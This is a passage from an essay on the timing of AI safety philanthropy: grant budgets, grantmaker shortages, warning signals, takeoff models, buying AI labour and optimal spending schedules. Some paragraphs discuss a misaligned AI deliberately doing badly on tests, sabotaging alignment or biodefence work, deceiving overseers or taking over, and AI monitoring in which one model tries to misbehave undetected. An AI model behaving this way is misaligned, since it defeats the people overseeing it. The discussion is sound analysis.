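The OpenAI Foundation has said the most about resilience. In his essay, Zaremba says the Foundation was completing more than $130 million in first grants for resilience. It expected to invest more than $1 billion across all its programmes in the following year, and $25 billion in the years ahead. The $25 billion also covers life sciences and has no end date. The Foundation defines resilience broadly enough to include the effects of AI on young people, so masks, secure software and food might get only a small part of the money.

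The OpenAI Foundation has already committed a good deal to life sciences, starting with $100 million for work on diseases such as Alzheimer's. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for medical datasets. Another $50 million is going to 163 community nonprofits, according to the Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). This is what one would expect from a new foundation, since established charities and universities can take large grants immediately. But spending has sped up, from about $41 million given away in 2025 to $1 billion approved in the past eight months, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The $1 billion is still only 0.6% of the Foundation's assets.

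Software defence looks like the most crowded area of resilience. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* says the company's separate $1 billion for cyberdefence includes cheaper access to its own security models. A donor who pays for AI tools that find software flaws would be competing with a company that makes them. Spare test systems and extra staff for a small hospital are probably a better purchase, because they are harder for OpenAI to supply.

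Nobody has promised comparable sums for respirators or food. Both can absorb large amounts before returns fall, because the ten millionth respirator protects a worker about as well as the first. The stock of 58 million respirators proposed for US essential workers would cost at most $2.9 billion, about 4% of what Anthropic's staff and the company's match may provide. Once somebody has bought that stock, further spending on respirators will do much less good. So if a large donor seems likely to appear before the respirators are needed, a small donor might do best to pay for the fit tests, designs and advocacy that would let the large donor buy them.

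Technical alignment research can absorb less money because supervisors are scarce. Extra money tends to raise salaries or fund weaker projects. Technical research is also the field AI company employees know best. In one discussion of the listing, several people expected most of the money from Anthropic's staff to go to technical safety research and little to advocacy or critics of the industry. Paul Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI Foundation's board in September could move some of the foundation's money the same way, though *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses the appointment as the bare minimum required by OpenAI's agreement with California.

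Technical alignment therefore seems more likely than masks or food to be crowded with donors in 2028. This is a reason to fund alignment early, apart from lead times. It is a much weaker reason to save money for resilience, because a field with few donors later probably has few donors today. A dollar for masks or food is therefore also worth more than average now.

### The shortage of people who choose grants

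Someone has to find each project, judge it and decide how much to give. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators in late 2025. The team gave about $40 million in 2024 and, after its staff had tripled, more than $140 million in 2025. It thought each dollar did about as much good as before. If that is right, good projects had been going without money because nobody had time to look at them.

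By one estimate, 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. If each handled about $47 million a year, as those three investigators did, giving away $10 billion a year would take more than 200 people. Coefficient Giving expected each new grantmaker to direct over $30 million in the first year, and perhaps over $100 million. It said that when it makes one fewer hire, the money that person would have directed usually goes unspent for another year. In May it had to extend a hiring deadline because too few people had applied.

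A sceptical reader doubted this, because they could name five established organisations that would each make good use of another $10 million. The reader also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund moves millions of dollars with the help of people it hires for a month or two. Coefficient Giving replied that some of those organisations wanted other donors, some could use more money but not well enough to beat Coefficient Giving's other options, and others were waiting for someone to review them. It also wanted new staff mainly to find gaps in the field and recruit founders to fill them, which takes far longer than judging applications.

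Both sides can be right, because they have different amounts in mind. Anyone who follows the field can place $50 million with five respected groups, but placing $5 billion requires organisations that don't exist yet. A small donor who wants to give this year can therefore rely on other people's research and give to a known group, while a very large donor has to build a team first. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit connects donors with scientific projects, says that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" (Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

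Grantmakers, like researchers, take time to train. Some of Coefficient Giving's successful hires came straight from university, but it can take on only a few new graduates before it needs more experienced managers. Paying to train grantmakers in 2026 could determine how much of the 2027 money is spent well. This is one of the few gifts that become more valuable when other donors plan to give later.

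### If the expected money doesn't arrive

The field has prepared for a windfall before. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became one of the largest donors to causes linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. By one participant's account, the money available for AI safety roughly doubled, and many people left their jobs to start organisations. When FTX collapsed in 2022, funding returned to its old level, but far more people were competing for it, and perhaps hundreds had made career changes that were hard to undo.

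Anthropic is a real business with large revenues, so a collapse of that kind is unlikely. But donors whose wealth comes from Anthropic could still give much less than people expect. The company's filing describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the pools tied to its share price lost about $12 billion within days of the listing. Pollard cites the historian Benjamin Soskis, who finds that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes, though he expects AI wealth to bring more urgency.

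This possibility makes some saving worthwhile. Suppose there is a 70% chance that new donors arrive and reduce the value of an extra dollar to a quarter of what it is today, and a 30% chance that they don't and the value stays the same. A dollar kept for later would then do, on average, 0.48 times as much good as a dollar given now, so savings would have to roughly double to make up the difference. But if organisations expand because they expect the new money, and face closure when it doesn't arrive, a dollar that rescues a good one might do three times as much good as a dollar today. That raises the average to 1.08, which makes saving slightly better. A field therefore needs a reserve more when its organisations have spent heavily in expectation of future donations.

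Donors can reduce the danger by promising an organisation two years of funding instead of one, or by asking it to grow only as fast as the money in hand allows. Wild Animal Initiative's director told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to depend too heavily on one funder. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, needs recipients to have phones, so it has raised money for a supply chain that can deliver many more of them. This preparation should be useful even if the windfall is small.

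Giving too fast can also do harm. A critic of Coefficient Giving said its early grant to OpenAI looks terrible in hindsight, and no later grant can undo what that one helped to build. Haste can also waste money. When one person suggested that donors raise salaries in AI safety, another replied that some grantees live on very little and do excellent work. One grantee had used a six-month grant of £10,000 to produce what was then among the most highly rated posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. Higher pay would attract some people who now work for AI companies, but the same money could support several people like that grantee.

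A donor who keeps a reserve in case other donors give less than expected should not hold it in AI shares. If Anthropic's share price fell by three quarters, its staff would give less and the organisations that had counted on them would need help, but a reserve held in Anthropic shares would have lost three quarters of its value too.

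## Keeping a reserve for the last months before transformative AI

A reserve helps only if the donor notices that transformative AI is close, spends the money, and still has time to receive what it buys. In the earlier formula, *q* is the chance that the warning is long enough for all this. It depends partly on how fast AI develops just before it becomes transformative and partly on what the donor has prepared.

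### What would count as a warning

Test scores are the easiest evidence to collect, but they probably won't show whether transformative AI is close. Ajeya Cotra, who then advised Coefficient Giving and now works at METR, explained why in an interview recorded in October 2025 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Scores on any one test rise quickly and then level off as models approach full marks, so researchers have to write a harder test. Cotra wouldn't conclude that a model with full marks on every current test could take over the world. She would most trust evidence that an AI company was making discoveries faster than it used to, which she calls a very late but very clear signal.

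The company may see that signal months before anyone else. If it is far enough ahead, it can keep its best model for internal use and sell one only slightly better than its competitors' models. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish their best internal test scores every three months, whether or not they release a product. She would also like to know what share of a company's code changes are both written and reviewed by AI, since progress can't become extremely fast while people have to approve everything. Companies are reluctant to publish such figures because competitors would learn from them. Staff might leak the news, but a rumour is more likely to convince an individual donor than a foundation's board.

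By this standard, the warning may already have come. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, is close to the evidence Cotra asked for. But later that month, Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts still differed by about a decade. A donor who waits for a sign every expert accepts could easily wait too long.

Acting on a false alarm about transformative AI wastes more money on some purchases than on others. A respirator bought two years too early still has most of its storage life left. Computing time can't be reused, and the same work might have cost far less a year later. It therefore makes sense to buy respirators on fairly weak evidence that transformative AI is close, and to wait for stronger evidence before spending heavily on AI labour.

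### Getting the money out

At Coefficient Giving, a fairly junior employee usually finds an opportunity and convinces a manager, who convinces someone more senior. Cotra counted two to four layers of approval. Nobody would let a junior employee decide how to spend a billion dollars, and Cotra didn't know what process would replace the usual one. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, could imagine a foundation's leaders hesitating for a long time because they feared spending $10 billion in response to an intelligence explosion that then fizzled out.

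Grantmakers can move quickly when someone else has already done part of the work. Cotra had never made a grant before FTX collapsed in 2022. She then made about 50 in roughly six weeks, to people whom FTX's foundation had promised money. She later designed a programme to fund tests of AI agents. It opened in late 2023, and its $25 million of grants took much longer to make. She had to work out what a good test would look like and explain it to applicants before she could choose among them.

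A donor with a reserve can do some of this in advance by keeping a list of approved recipients, agreeing which signs will trigger spending, and authorising a few named people to spend a set amount without further approval. This costs very little and could add several months to the time available for deliveries.

### How fast takeoff might be

A simple model shows why forecasts of takeoff differ so much. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much developers can achieve with a given amount of computing power. Research improves it at the rate

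dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × R

where *R* is research effort and β measures how much harder further progress becomes as the software improves. Once AI does the research, better software also means better researchers. Suppose each doubling of *S* doubles the quality of research *m* times, while the supply of computing power stays fixed. Then R is proportional to S^m, and dividing both sides by S gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^(m − β)

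Each doubling takes less time than the one before if *m* is larger than β, and more time if it is smaller. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, then take 13 months if *m* − β is 0.5, 40 months if it is zero, and 25 years if it is −0.5. Modest disagreements about two hard-to-measure quantities can thus change the forecast from a takeoff of about a year to one of decades. More chips would speed up the slow cases, and experiments that can't be rushed would slow down the fast ones.

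The essay *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, from May 2026, reports that Tom Davidson of Forethought guesses there is a 50% chance of such a software feedback loop. It argues that doubling research effort has tended to more than double software performance, but that physical labour holds back the growth of the whole economy. Cotra expected that, by default, it would take about 12 months to get from the automation of AI research to vastly superhuman AI, and she hoped the world would stretch this to ten years or more. Erdil doubts that software alone could sustain such a loop for long. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of progress in a decade, which doesn't require the loop and would give donors much more time.

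The table compares three warning periods with the lead times from earlier sections. It allows four months for a donor to recognise the warning, approve the money and sign a contract.

| Purchase | Time from order to use | Two-week warning | One-year warning | Three-year warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time for a research method that already works | Days | Too late | About eight months of work | More than two and a half years of work |
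| Masks from idle production lines | Two months to double output | Too late | In time | In time |
| Masks from new production lines | Most of a year | Too late | Slightly too late | In time |
| A vaccine at Covid speed | 326 days to authorisation | Too late | Too late | In time |
| A researcher who can work unsupervised | Probably over two years | Too late | Too late | In time, but with only months left |

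If the donor had prepared well enough to act in two weeks instead of four months, the new production lines would be running before a one-year warning ended, and regulators would authorise the vaccine in the last month.

We can put that difference into the condition for holding a reserve. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the warning lasts under a month, a 45% chance that it lasts a year and a 30% chance that it lasts three years. For masks from new lines, *q* is 30% if the decision takes four months and 75% if it takes two weeks. If the money grows by 20% in the meantime and buys as much per dollar as before, the reserve is worth 0.36 with the four-month decision and 0.90 with the two-week one. Buying today is worth 0.95 if the masks have a 95% chance of being ready in time. So preparation makes the reserve two and a half times as valuable, but the donor should still buy the masks now.

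A software-driven takeoff is particularly bad for buying physical goods late. AI systems might do years of research in a few months, while factories still need as long as before to install machines and ship goods. AI might design a good countermeasure but be little help in making ten billion units of it. For this reason, Cotra names stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines as prime candidates for early work.

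The danger may also peak before transformative AI arrives. In a comment on the forum copy of Manifund's reply to MacAskill, one reader argues that the risk of nuclear war and pandemics gets much higher close to the arrival of human-level AI. The reader wants donors to fund resilience well before then, including trials of crops in simulated nuclear winter conditions and pilot factories for food. If this is right, the useful warning time is the time until the risk rises, which may be much shorter than the time until transformative AI. Masks delivered in the last month of a one-year warning would come after most of the period when people needed them.

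### The gap between first appearance and wide spread

Donors may get a longer and more predictable warning of some dangers from human misuse. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a new capability is expensive at first and then quickly becomes cheap. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. She uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the period that starts when people can clearly foresee what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and ends when the capability is widely available.

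Suppose the first model that can help a novice attack a power grid runs only in a leading laboratory, and comparable models become freely available two years later. Utilities could use those two years to fix software, train staff and plan how to restore power after an attack. They could also use the laboratory's model to look for weaknesses before attackers have a comparable one. Toner's suggestions for biological threats include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and building factories that can quickly increase vaccine production.

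Two years is longer than most of the lead times in the table, so a reserve for this kind of danger could work. The sign is also easier to recognise, because companies test their models for dangerous capabilities and publish some of the results. But in biology, a donor who is waiting for a clear sign has probably waited long enough. Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were on the cusp of giving such help. That report was in the safety documentation for Deep Research, a product released in early 2025.

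Funders can lengthen the buffer by supporting better forecasts and tests, which make it start sooner, and short delays before companies openly release new capabilities, which make it end later. Toner supports such delays but opposes trying to stop the spread permanently, because as the capability gets cheaper, governments would have to watch more and more people and it would still spread. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) makes a similar point by comparison with nuclear weapons. Limiting their spread took an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is a physical material that inspectors can look for.

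Toner says the argument doesn't cover a takeover by AI. The buffer protects people because a company that doesn't intend to attack anyone usually gets a dangerous capability first, and attackers get it later. A misaligned system inside the leading laboratory would have the capability on the first day, so defenders would have no time to prepare, and the best model they could ask for help might be the attacker. If the system deliberately did badly on tests, defenders might not get the forecast that starts the buffer either.

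Toner also doubts that the buffer will be enough if AI advances very fast, with several new threats arriving within a few years. Better techniques might suddenly make models already on people's laptops much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning. A donor should therefore keep a reserve only for the parts of misuse defence that can't yet be specified, such as countermeasures to an unfamiliar kind of attack. The donor should still pay early for the slow work that helps against most attacks.

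### Why alignment might be the late purchase

AI labour reverses the usual assumption about which cause can wait, because training a researcher takes years but a funder can buy computing time in minutes. Cotra said that more than 80% of her employer's grant money went to salaries. She thought that in a few years AI might do better work than most of the people her employer funded, and that most of the money should then go to model access or rented chips. She wanted her employer to track the share of its grants already spent this way, to see whether it was rising as fast as AI improved.

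MacAskill and Davidson argue in their July discussion for Forethought that AI systems that can truly replace human workers would remove the hiring problem that makes organisations hard to expand. They also expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster than large institutions. Donors could then fund alignment work without waiting for slow recruitment and supervision. Faster progress would shorten the lead time for research but barely change the lead time for a mask factory.

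One analyst estimated in spring 2026 that almost $100 billion was available for AI safety, and thinks there is about 30 times more money than safety organisations can use. The analyst thinks only two uses might absorb almost any amount. One is AI labour during an intelligence explosion, and the other is buying control of distant galaxies, which looks worse than today's grants. But the analyst calls the value of AI labour very uncertain and doesn't assume that donors could spend even $10 billion on it well.

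The analyst recommends spending more now, however much AI labour turns out to be worth, on the assumption that funding will increase later. The field can also keep paying for human researchers at its recent rate and still have most of its money left when AI labour is ready. If savings double every year, which the analyst considers possible for a good investor, $2 billion today would cover spending of $1 billion a year for eight years. Even at a 7% return, it would take $6.4 billion.

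One safety researcher has proposed a way to find out whether large sums of AI labour can be useful before committing them. A funder would pay for each project in stages:

| Stage | Salaries and other costs | Computing | What the team has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $2 million | $3 million | More spending leads to more of some useful result |
| Second grant | $4 million | $10 million | The pattern continues with little or no slowing |
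| Third grant | $8 million | $100 million | The results are useful in practice at that scale |

At the start, the team and the funder agree on what evidence would justify the next grant. For example, a team might use AI to search a model for misaligned behaviour and count the serious, distinct problems that a human expert confirms. If the team finds many more real problems with ten times the money, the funder pays for the next stage, possibly within months. If not, the funder has lost about $5 million. Across all three stages, 89% of the $127 million goes to computing, almost the opposite of Cotra's figure for existing grants.

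The researcher expects this to work best for monitoring, where one AI system tries to misbehave undetected and another tries to catch it. The two can practise against each other millions of times, and each attempt has a clear result. Conceptual research is harder to scale because it is harder to score. In any area, a system may also learn to raise its score without making anything safer. The proposal allows for some projects failing this way, and it is useful to discover such a failure for $5 million before spending $100 million.

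The staged grants are readiness spending for AI labour. A team that has completed the second stage has working software, staff who understand it and a funder who trusts the team, so it could spend $100 million soon after a warning. A donor who started only after the warning would have to put all this in place during the months when the money was supposed to be spent on AI labour.

### How good AI labour is, and what it costs

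Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1.3 million today would cost $100,000 next year, provided today's models can do it. The best models are still fairly expensive. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as $40 per million output tokens, each about three quarters of a word. A million dollars would buy 25 billion output tokens, not counting the cost of input.

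A customer can also pay twice the price to get answers 2.5 times as fast, which Mowshowitz calls a remarkably good deal. The faster service could be especially valuable in a short warning period. If a chain of research steps takes ten months and the model's speed is the only limit, the faster service cuts it to four. Money could then speed up some work that has to be done in sequence, which hiring more people can't do.

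Models are already very good at part of the research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests how well they choose experiments and draw conclusions from the results. On each of eight open-ended AI research problems, the model being evaluated directs the work and a separate AI system writes the code. That system is the same in every run, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each run ends after 40 hours on a powerful chip or 120 hours in total. At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each problem, and the model is compared with the best of their attempts.

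The best of 20 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, matched the results of experts who used 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead may be small. On average, a run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Since December 2025 this efficiency has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

The trend looks much slower when measured by the quality of the final result, which doubles every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. That is a gain of about 1.8 times a year, compared with 16 times for efficiency. For a donor, efficiency matters most if a team already knows what a good result looks like but lacks computing power. The slower trend is probably the better guide when nobody yet knows how to get a good enough result.

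TasteVal also tells the model which problem to work on. Choosing which problems are worth solving is a separate skill, and models are much weaker at it. In August, researchers at Anthropic reported a test using 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for safety research. Experienced safety researchers had said which proposal in each pair they preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time at its highest effort setting and 48% at low effort. Guessing would give 50%, and another human researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time.

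Epoch AI tests models on work its staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judges the results by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the leading models met about 65% of the requirements in October. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 65%. But none of the six models tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

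A donor can already buy useful work on well-defined safety problems but still needs people to choose the problems and judge the results. That could change within a year or two, so small tests are worth repeating often.

### Whether falling prices justify waiting

The simple rule from the section on lead times considers only how a single dollar is spent and leaves out how much cheap AI labour everyone else will buy. By that rule, the case for waiting to buy AI labour looks overwhelming. A 13-fold annual fall in price gives *g* a value of 256% a year, higher than any hazard rate in the November forecasts.

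The logarithmic model from the previous section accounts for other funders' spending. Suppose the deadline is the end of either this year or next, and other funders will spend $1 billion on AI labour this year and $2 billion next year. Their $2 billion will buy as much work next year as $26 billion would today. A donor who waits gets 13 times as much work per dollar, but adds it to a two-year total 27 times as large as this year's.

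If there is a one in three chance that the deadline comes this year, a dollar spent now does about 12% more good than a dollar saved, despite the enormous fall in the price of labour. Without that fall, it would do 2.5 times as much good as a saved dollar. If the chance is 12%, a saved dollar does almost three times as much good as one spent now. Cheaper labour therefore makes the case for waiting much stronger, but spending now can still be better when the chance of the deadline coming this year is high.

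The model also assumes that the usefulness of a given amount of safety work doesn't depend on what AI developers do with the same cheap labour. But developers can use it to improve their AI systems, which may create new safety problems and bring the deadline closer. A donor who expects the price to fall 13-fold should also expect developers to do much more research.

### Whether anyone will sell it

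Cotra saw two ways an outside funder could fail to get AI labour. The leading company might keep its best model to itself, or the price might be too high because the company would rather use its chips to train the next model. She expected the first problem to be fairly unlikely at the start of an intelligence explosion. The leading companies were then about a month apart, and each needed revenue and had competitors ready to take its customers.

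That could change quickly if progress speeds up. In the earlier case, ten doublings of software efficiency take 13 months. If a second company follows the same path one month behind, the leader's software is 15% more efficient at the start and 11 times as efficient after ten doublings. The second company's model may then be no substitute for the leader's, and the leader has less reason to sell. A reserve for AI labour may therefore work best early in the warning period, which leaves even less time to decide.

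A funder can partly protect itself against rising computing prices by owning shares in chip makers, or by owning chips and renting them out until it needs them. If computing becomes scarce, the shares or chips gain value too. AI shares suit this kind of reserve because their value rises with the price of what the funder plans to buy, but they are a poor choice for a reserve meant to rescue organisations after AI wealth collapses. A funder that owns chips still needs permission to run the best models on them, and it would be better to sign that agreement while companies are competing for customers.

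AI companies could do far more safety work with their own models than donors could buy. Cotra says the published plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely on AI to help make later AI safe, but she knew of no commitment to devote a particular share of their AI labour to this work. She imagines a company whose AI labour is equivalent to 100,000 very capable people, with 100 of them working on safety. Persuading it to raise that share from 0.1% to 1% would add the equivalent of 900 researchers. A donor might achieve more by advocating early for such a commitment than by holding a large reserve.

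Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail because companies redirect too little labour, since every company will be under pressure to stay ahead. Some people expect companies to redirect enough anyway, because the leading company has an obvious interest in keeping control of its systems. If Cotra is right, outside money will still be useful late, but it will be a small share of the effort.

### Checking the work, and trusting the worker

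Suppose a safety project takes ten weeks, including two that people spend checking the results. Even if AI does the other eight weeks' work instantly, the project still takes two weeks, so more money can make it at most five times faster. Theoretical work has a similar limit. Cotra gives the example of 100 AI systems working on a problem that needs three or four insights in sequence. One of them will find the first insight sooner than a single system working alone would, but then they all have to look for the second.

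People also find it hard to judge which safety research is good. In the Anthropic study, researchers' first ratings of the proposals matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed the ratings and kept only those they were confident about. If experts have to talk through each proposal to do much better than chance, they can't review thousands a week. Models may not be ready to take over, since Hong found that they preferred their own output to better human work.

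Companies can measure gains in capability more easily than gains in safety, so AI may automate capabilities research first, and safety research may lag furthest behind just when systems become dangerous. AI could become excellent at improving AI while remaining poor at everything a donor wants to buy. Cotra notes, more hopefully, that much of today's safety research closely resembles ordinary machine learning research, and that her friends in safety research were already working much faster with AI.

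A misaligned AI might also do the work badly on purpose. It would have a reason to sabotage alignment research, which could expose or correct it. Cotra points out that it would also have a reason to sabotage work on biological defence, because it might later want to threaten people with a pathogen. So buying resilience research from AI doesn't avoid the problem. People could check all of the AI's work, which is slow, or check less and risk giving it an opportunity to take over.

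Cotra is fairly optimistic that *control* techniques, which aim to get safe and useful work from a model even if it is misaligned, will be good enough for early systems that aren't yet far more capable than people. But someone has to develop and test them first. If nobody can trust AI labour without these techniques, they are worth funding before almost any other research, because the reserve's value depends on them. For a donor who thinks alignment is so hard that even early systems will deceive their overseers, the reserve is worth little, and the money would do more good if spent now on human research or on slowing AI development.

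### How much to leave for later

MacAskill and Davidson give two further reasons for a large reserve. They think AI investments could plausibly return 10 to 100 times the original sum, and that donors shouldn't treat the arrival of human-level AI as a hard deadline. A tenfold return would make up for a low chance of adequate warning, since the reserve would need to work only about one time in ten.

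But most donors who expect this already own AI shares. Manifund gives the example of someone who could provide $1 billion this year, half of all philanthropic funding. If that person waits for the money to grow tenfold, the $100 billion a year still to come from other donors may grow tenfold too. The donor's $10 billion would then be 1% of $1 trillion. Manifund assumes that impact depends on a donor's share of the total, so waiting would reduce this donor's impact by a factor of 50.

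A commenter on Manifund's reply quotes Mowshowitz, who thinks anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible. Another commenter defends MacAskill by noting that his aims are different. MacAskill thinks that, if humanity survives, some possible futures are vastly better than others, and it may be clearer how to steer towards them once the explosion has started. That is a reasonable case for saving, but a weaker one for a donor who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe on the way.

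Some opportunities will also have passed by then. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that what politicians say about AI in 2026 will shape the 2028 campaign, so money spent after they have settled their positions will buy less influence. If governments have to approve a slowdown or to require companies to put more AI labour into safety, advocates need to make these policies familiar years earlier.

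MacAskill accepts part of this. He compares ordinary giving, investing, and spending now so that later money can do more, and thinks the last will often look best. Manifund replies that most ordinary giving already makes later money do more, by creating organisations and teaching donors what works. MacAskill and Manifund therefore disagree more about total spending than about the next grant. He sees good opportunities to spend perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while Manifund thinks funders could find many more if they tried.

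A foundation with tens of billions of dollars will almost unavoidably hold a reserve, because it can't spend that much well in one or two years. It should use that time to run staged tests of AI labour, arrange access to models and set up a fast approval process. A donor with $1 million can spend it well in that time, and would gain little from holding it for a market in which others may spend billions. That donor could instead pay someone to keep drafts, failed experiments and reviewers' comments in a form that later models can learn from. These records cost little to make while the researchers still remember what went wrong, and would be difficult to reconstruct in the last few months.

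## Models that compute a full spending schedule

Two published models calculate how much donors should spend in each period until transformative AI arrives. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) uses a simple model to test the intuition that donors should spend faster if AI is close. Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a more detailed model for the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2022. Both models treat all AI safety donors as a single funder. In Dickens's model, the funder never spends more than 5% of its money in a year, while in Cook and Corlouer's it sometimes spends 35%.

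### Dickens's model

The funder starts with a fixed sum and decides once per decade, for two centuries, what share to spend on safety research. The rest earns a return of *r* a year. If K₁ is the money at the start and s₁ is the share spent in the first decade, the second decade begins with

K₂ = K₁ × (1 − s₁) × (1 + r)^10

and so on. Some total amount of research is enough to make AI safe, but nobody knows how much. If the funder has reached that threshold when AI arrives, it can spend its remaining money on other good things. If it hasn't, everyone dies. The funder therefore picks the shares that maximise the sum, over all the decades, of

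chance that AI arrives in that decade × chance that the research so far is enough × log(money left)

The arrival date and the threshold both follow log-normal distributions, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. This allows for very late dates, so someone whose median estimate for AI's arrival is 30 years away can still find 300 years plausible.

| Median arrival | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
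| 10 years away | 5% a year in the first decade, then 1 to 2% if AI hasn't arrived |
| About 30 years away | 3% a year at its peak |
| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

In the middle case, substantial spending starts once the median date is within a few decades and falls after that date passes. Dickens calls this a toy model and concludes only that shorter timelines do seem to justify faster spending, and that people who believe so are not simply misjudging compound growth.

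The low rates depend heavily on the value the model assigns to leftover money. William Kiely objected in a reply to Dickens that if friendly AI can handle all later dangers, the future is enormously valuable whether or not donors have much money left, so they should maximise the chance of reaching that future. Dickens didn't think this was obvious. He argued that a model in which donors can spend only on AI safety will favour spending a lot on it, so the result is stronger if it holds when the money has another use. Kiely suggested setting aside a separate sum for other causes instead, because it seemed strange to allow other spending only after AI arrives. Dickens replied that allowing only one use for the money before then made the model easier to solve.

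Another difficulty is that the logarithm, taken literally, makes the best spending rate depend partly on the choice of units. Suppose the funder could raise the chance of safe AI by giving up half of the money it will have left. If that money is 100 in the model's units, its logarithm is 4.6, and halving the money lowers the logarithm by 0.7. Giving up the money is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by at least 18%, for instance from 50% to 59%. If the funder counts the same money in units a thousand times smaller, the logarithm is 11.5, and a rise from 50% to a little over 53% is enough.

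### Cook and Corlouer's equations

Cook and Corlouer's funder chooses two amounts at every moment: x_R for research and x_I for influence. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled people and safe models that the funder controls. Influence is the funder's control over how others develop AI, through personal contacts or through laws, for example. Three equations describe how the funder's money *M*, research *R* and influence *I* change:

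dM/dt = r(t) × M − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^(η_R) × R^(α_R) + λ_R × R

dI/dt = x_I^(η_I) × I^(α_I) × c(t) + λ_I × I

Money grows at the rate r(t) and shrinks as the funder spends it. The lower the exponents η, the faster returns to spending diminish within a year. With η set to 0.3 for research, doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research. Spending $100 million a year for ten years therefore yields five times as much research as spending $1 billion in one year.

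The exponents α describe whether having more research or influence makes the next unit cheaper. The rates λ are negative because research goes out of date and contacts lose their positions. The factor c(t) falls over time as more people compete to influence AI developers.

Research and influence together determine *preparedness*, S:

S = (γ × R^ρ + (1 − γ) × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight on research, and ρ sets how well research and influence can replace each other. If ρ is 1, plenty of research can fully make up for a lack of influence. If ρ is very negative, the scarcer of the two limits progress. Cook and Corlouer chose 0.3 because they saw alignment as mainly a technical problem, but one that nobody could solve in practice without influencing developers.

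The chance that AI goes well, if it arrives at that moment, follows an S-shaped curve:

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

S₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success, and *l* sets how steep the curve is. Extra preparedness helps most when the chance of success is 50%. At the same *l*, one more unit adds 2.8 times as much to the chance of success there as it does at 10%, and 6.5 times as much as it does at 4%.

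The funder's objective is to maximise

U = ∫ from 0 to ∞ of Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) describes how likely AI is to arrive at time *t*, and *d* allows for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. U is roughly the overall chance that AI goes well. Money left over counts for nothing.

### How optimal control finds the schedule

The funder has to choose two whole curves of spending over time. *Optimal control*, a branch of mathematics for such problems, attaches a price to each stock. The price v_R, for example, is the amount by which U would rise if the funder had one more unit of research at that moment. The *Hamiltonian* adds up what the funder gains immediately and the value of the changes in its stocks:

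H = Q × p × e^(−dt) + v_M × dM/dt + v_R × dR/dt + v_I × dI/dt

On the best schedule, no small change in spending can raise H. For research, with η_R at 0.3 and α_R at zero, this means

v_R × 0.3 × x_R^(−0.7) = v_M

The left side is the value of the research that the last dollar buys, and the right side is the value of saving that dollar. If research becomes twice as valuable relative to money, the funder should spend 2.7 times as much on it.

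Without a warning, the value of an extra dollar, v_M, falls at the rate of return, because a dollar held earlier has longer to grow. The value of an extra unit of research depends on all the later dates when AI might arrive and the research might help. It reaches zero at the end of the period the model covers, by which time the funder must have spent all its money.

The computer has to find a path that fits both the stocks at the start and these conditions at the end. Cook and Corlouer used a standard numerical solver and then searched for improvements. They couldn't guarantee that the resulting schedules were the best possible, so the gains they report may be too low even if the model is right.

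### The 2022 inputs and results

The model has around 40 inputs. Cook supplied the estimates after thinking about each for at least five minutes, and sometimes for no longer.

| Input | Value chosen in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Money committed to AI risk | $4 billion |
| Growth of that money | 20% a year, falling towards 8.5% |
| Other risks (d) | 2% a year |
| Returns to spending (η) | 0.3 for research, 0.2 for influence |
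| Effect of existing stock (α) | None for research; doubling influence makes each dollar buy 23% more of it |
| Loss of research | 3% a year, or half in 23 years |
| Loss of influence | Half in 2.8 years |
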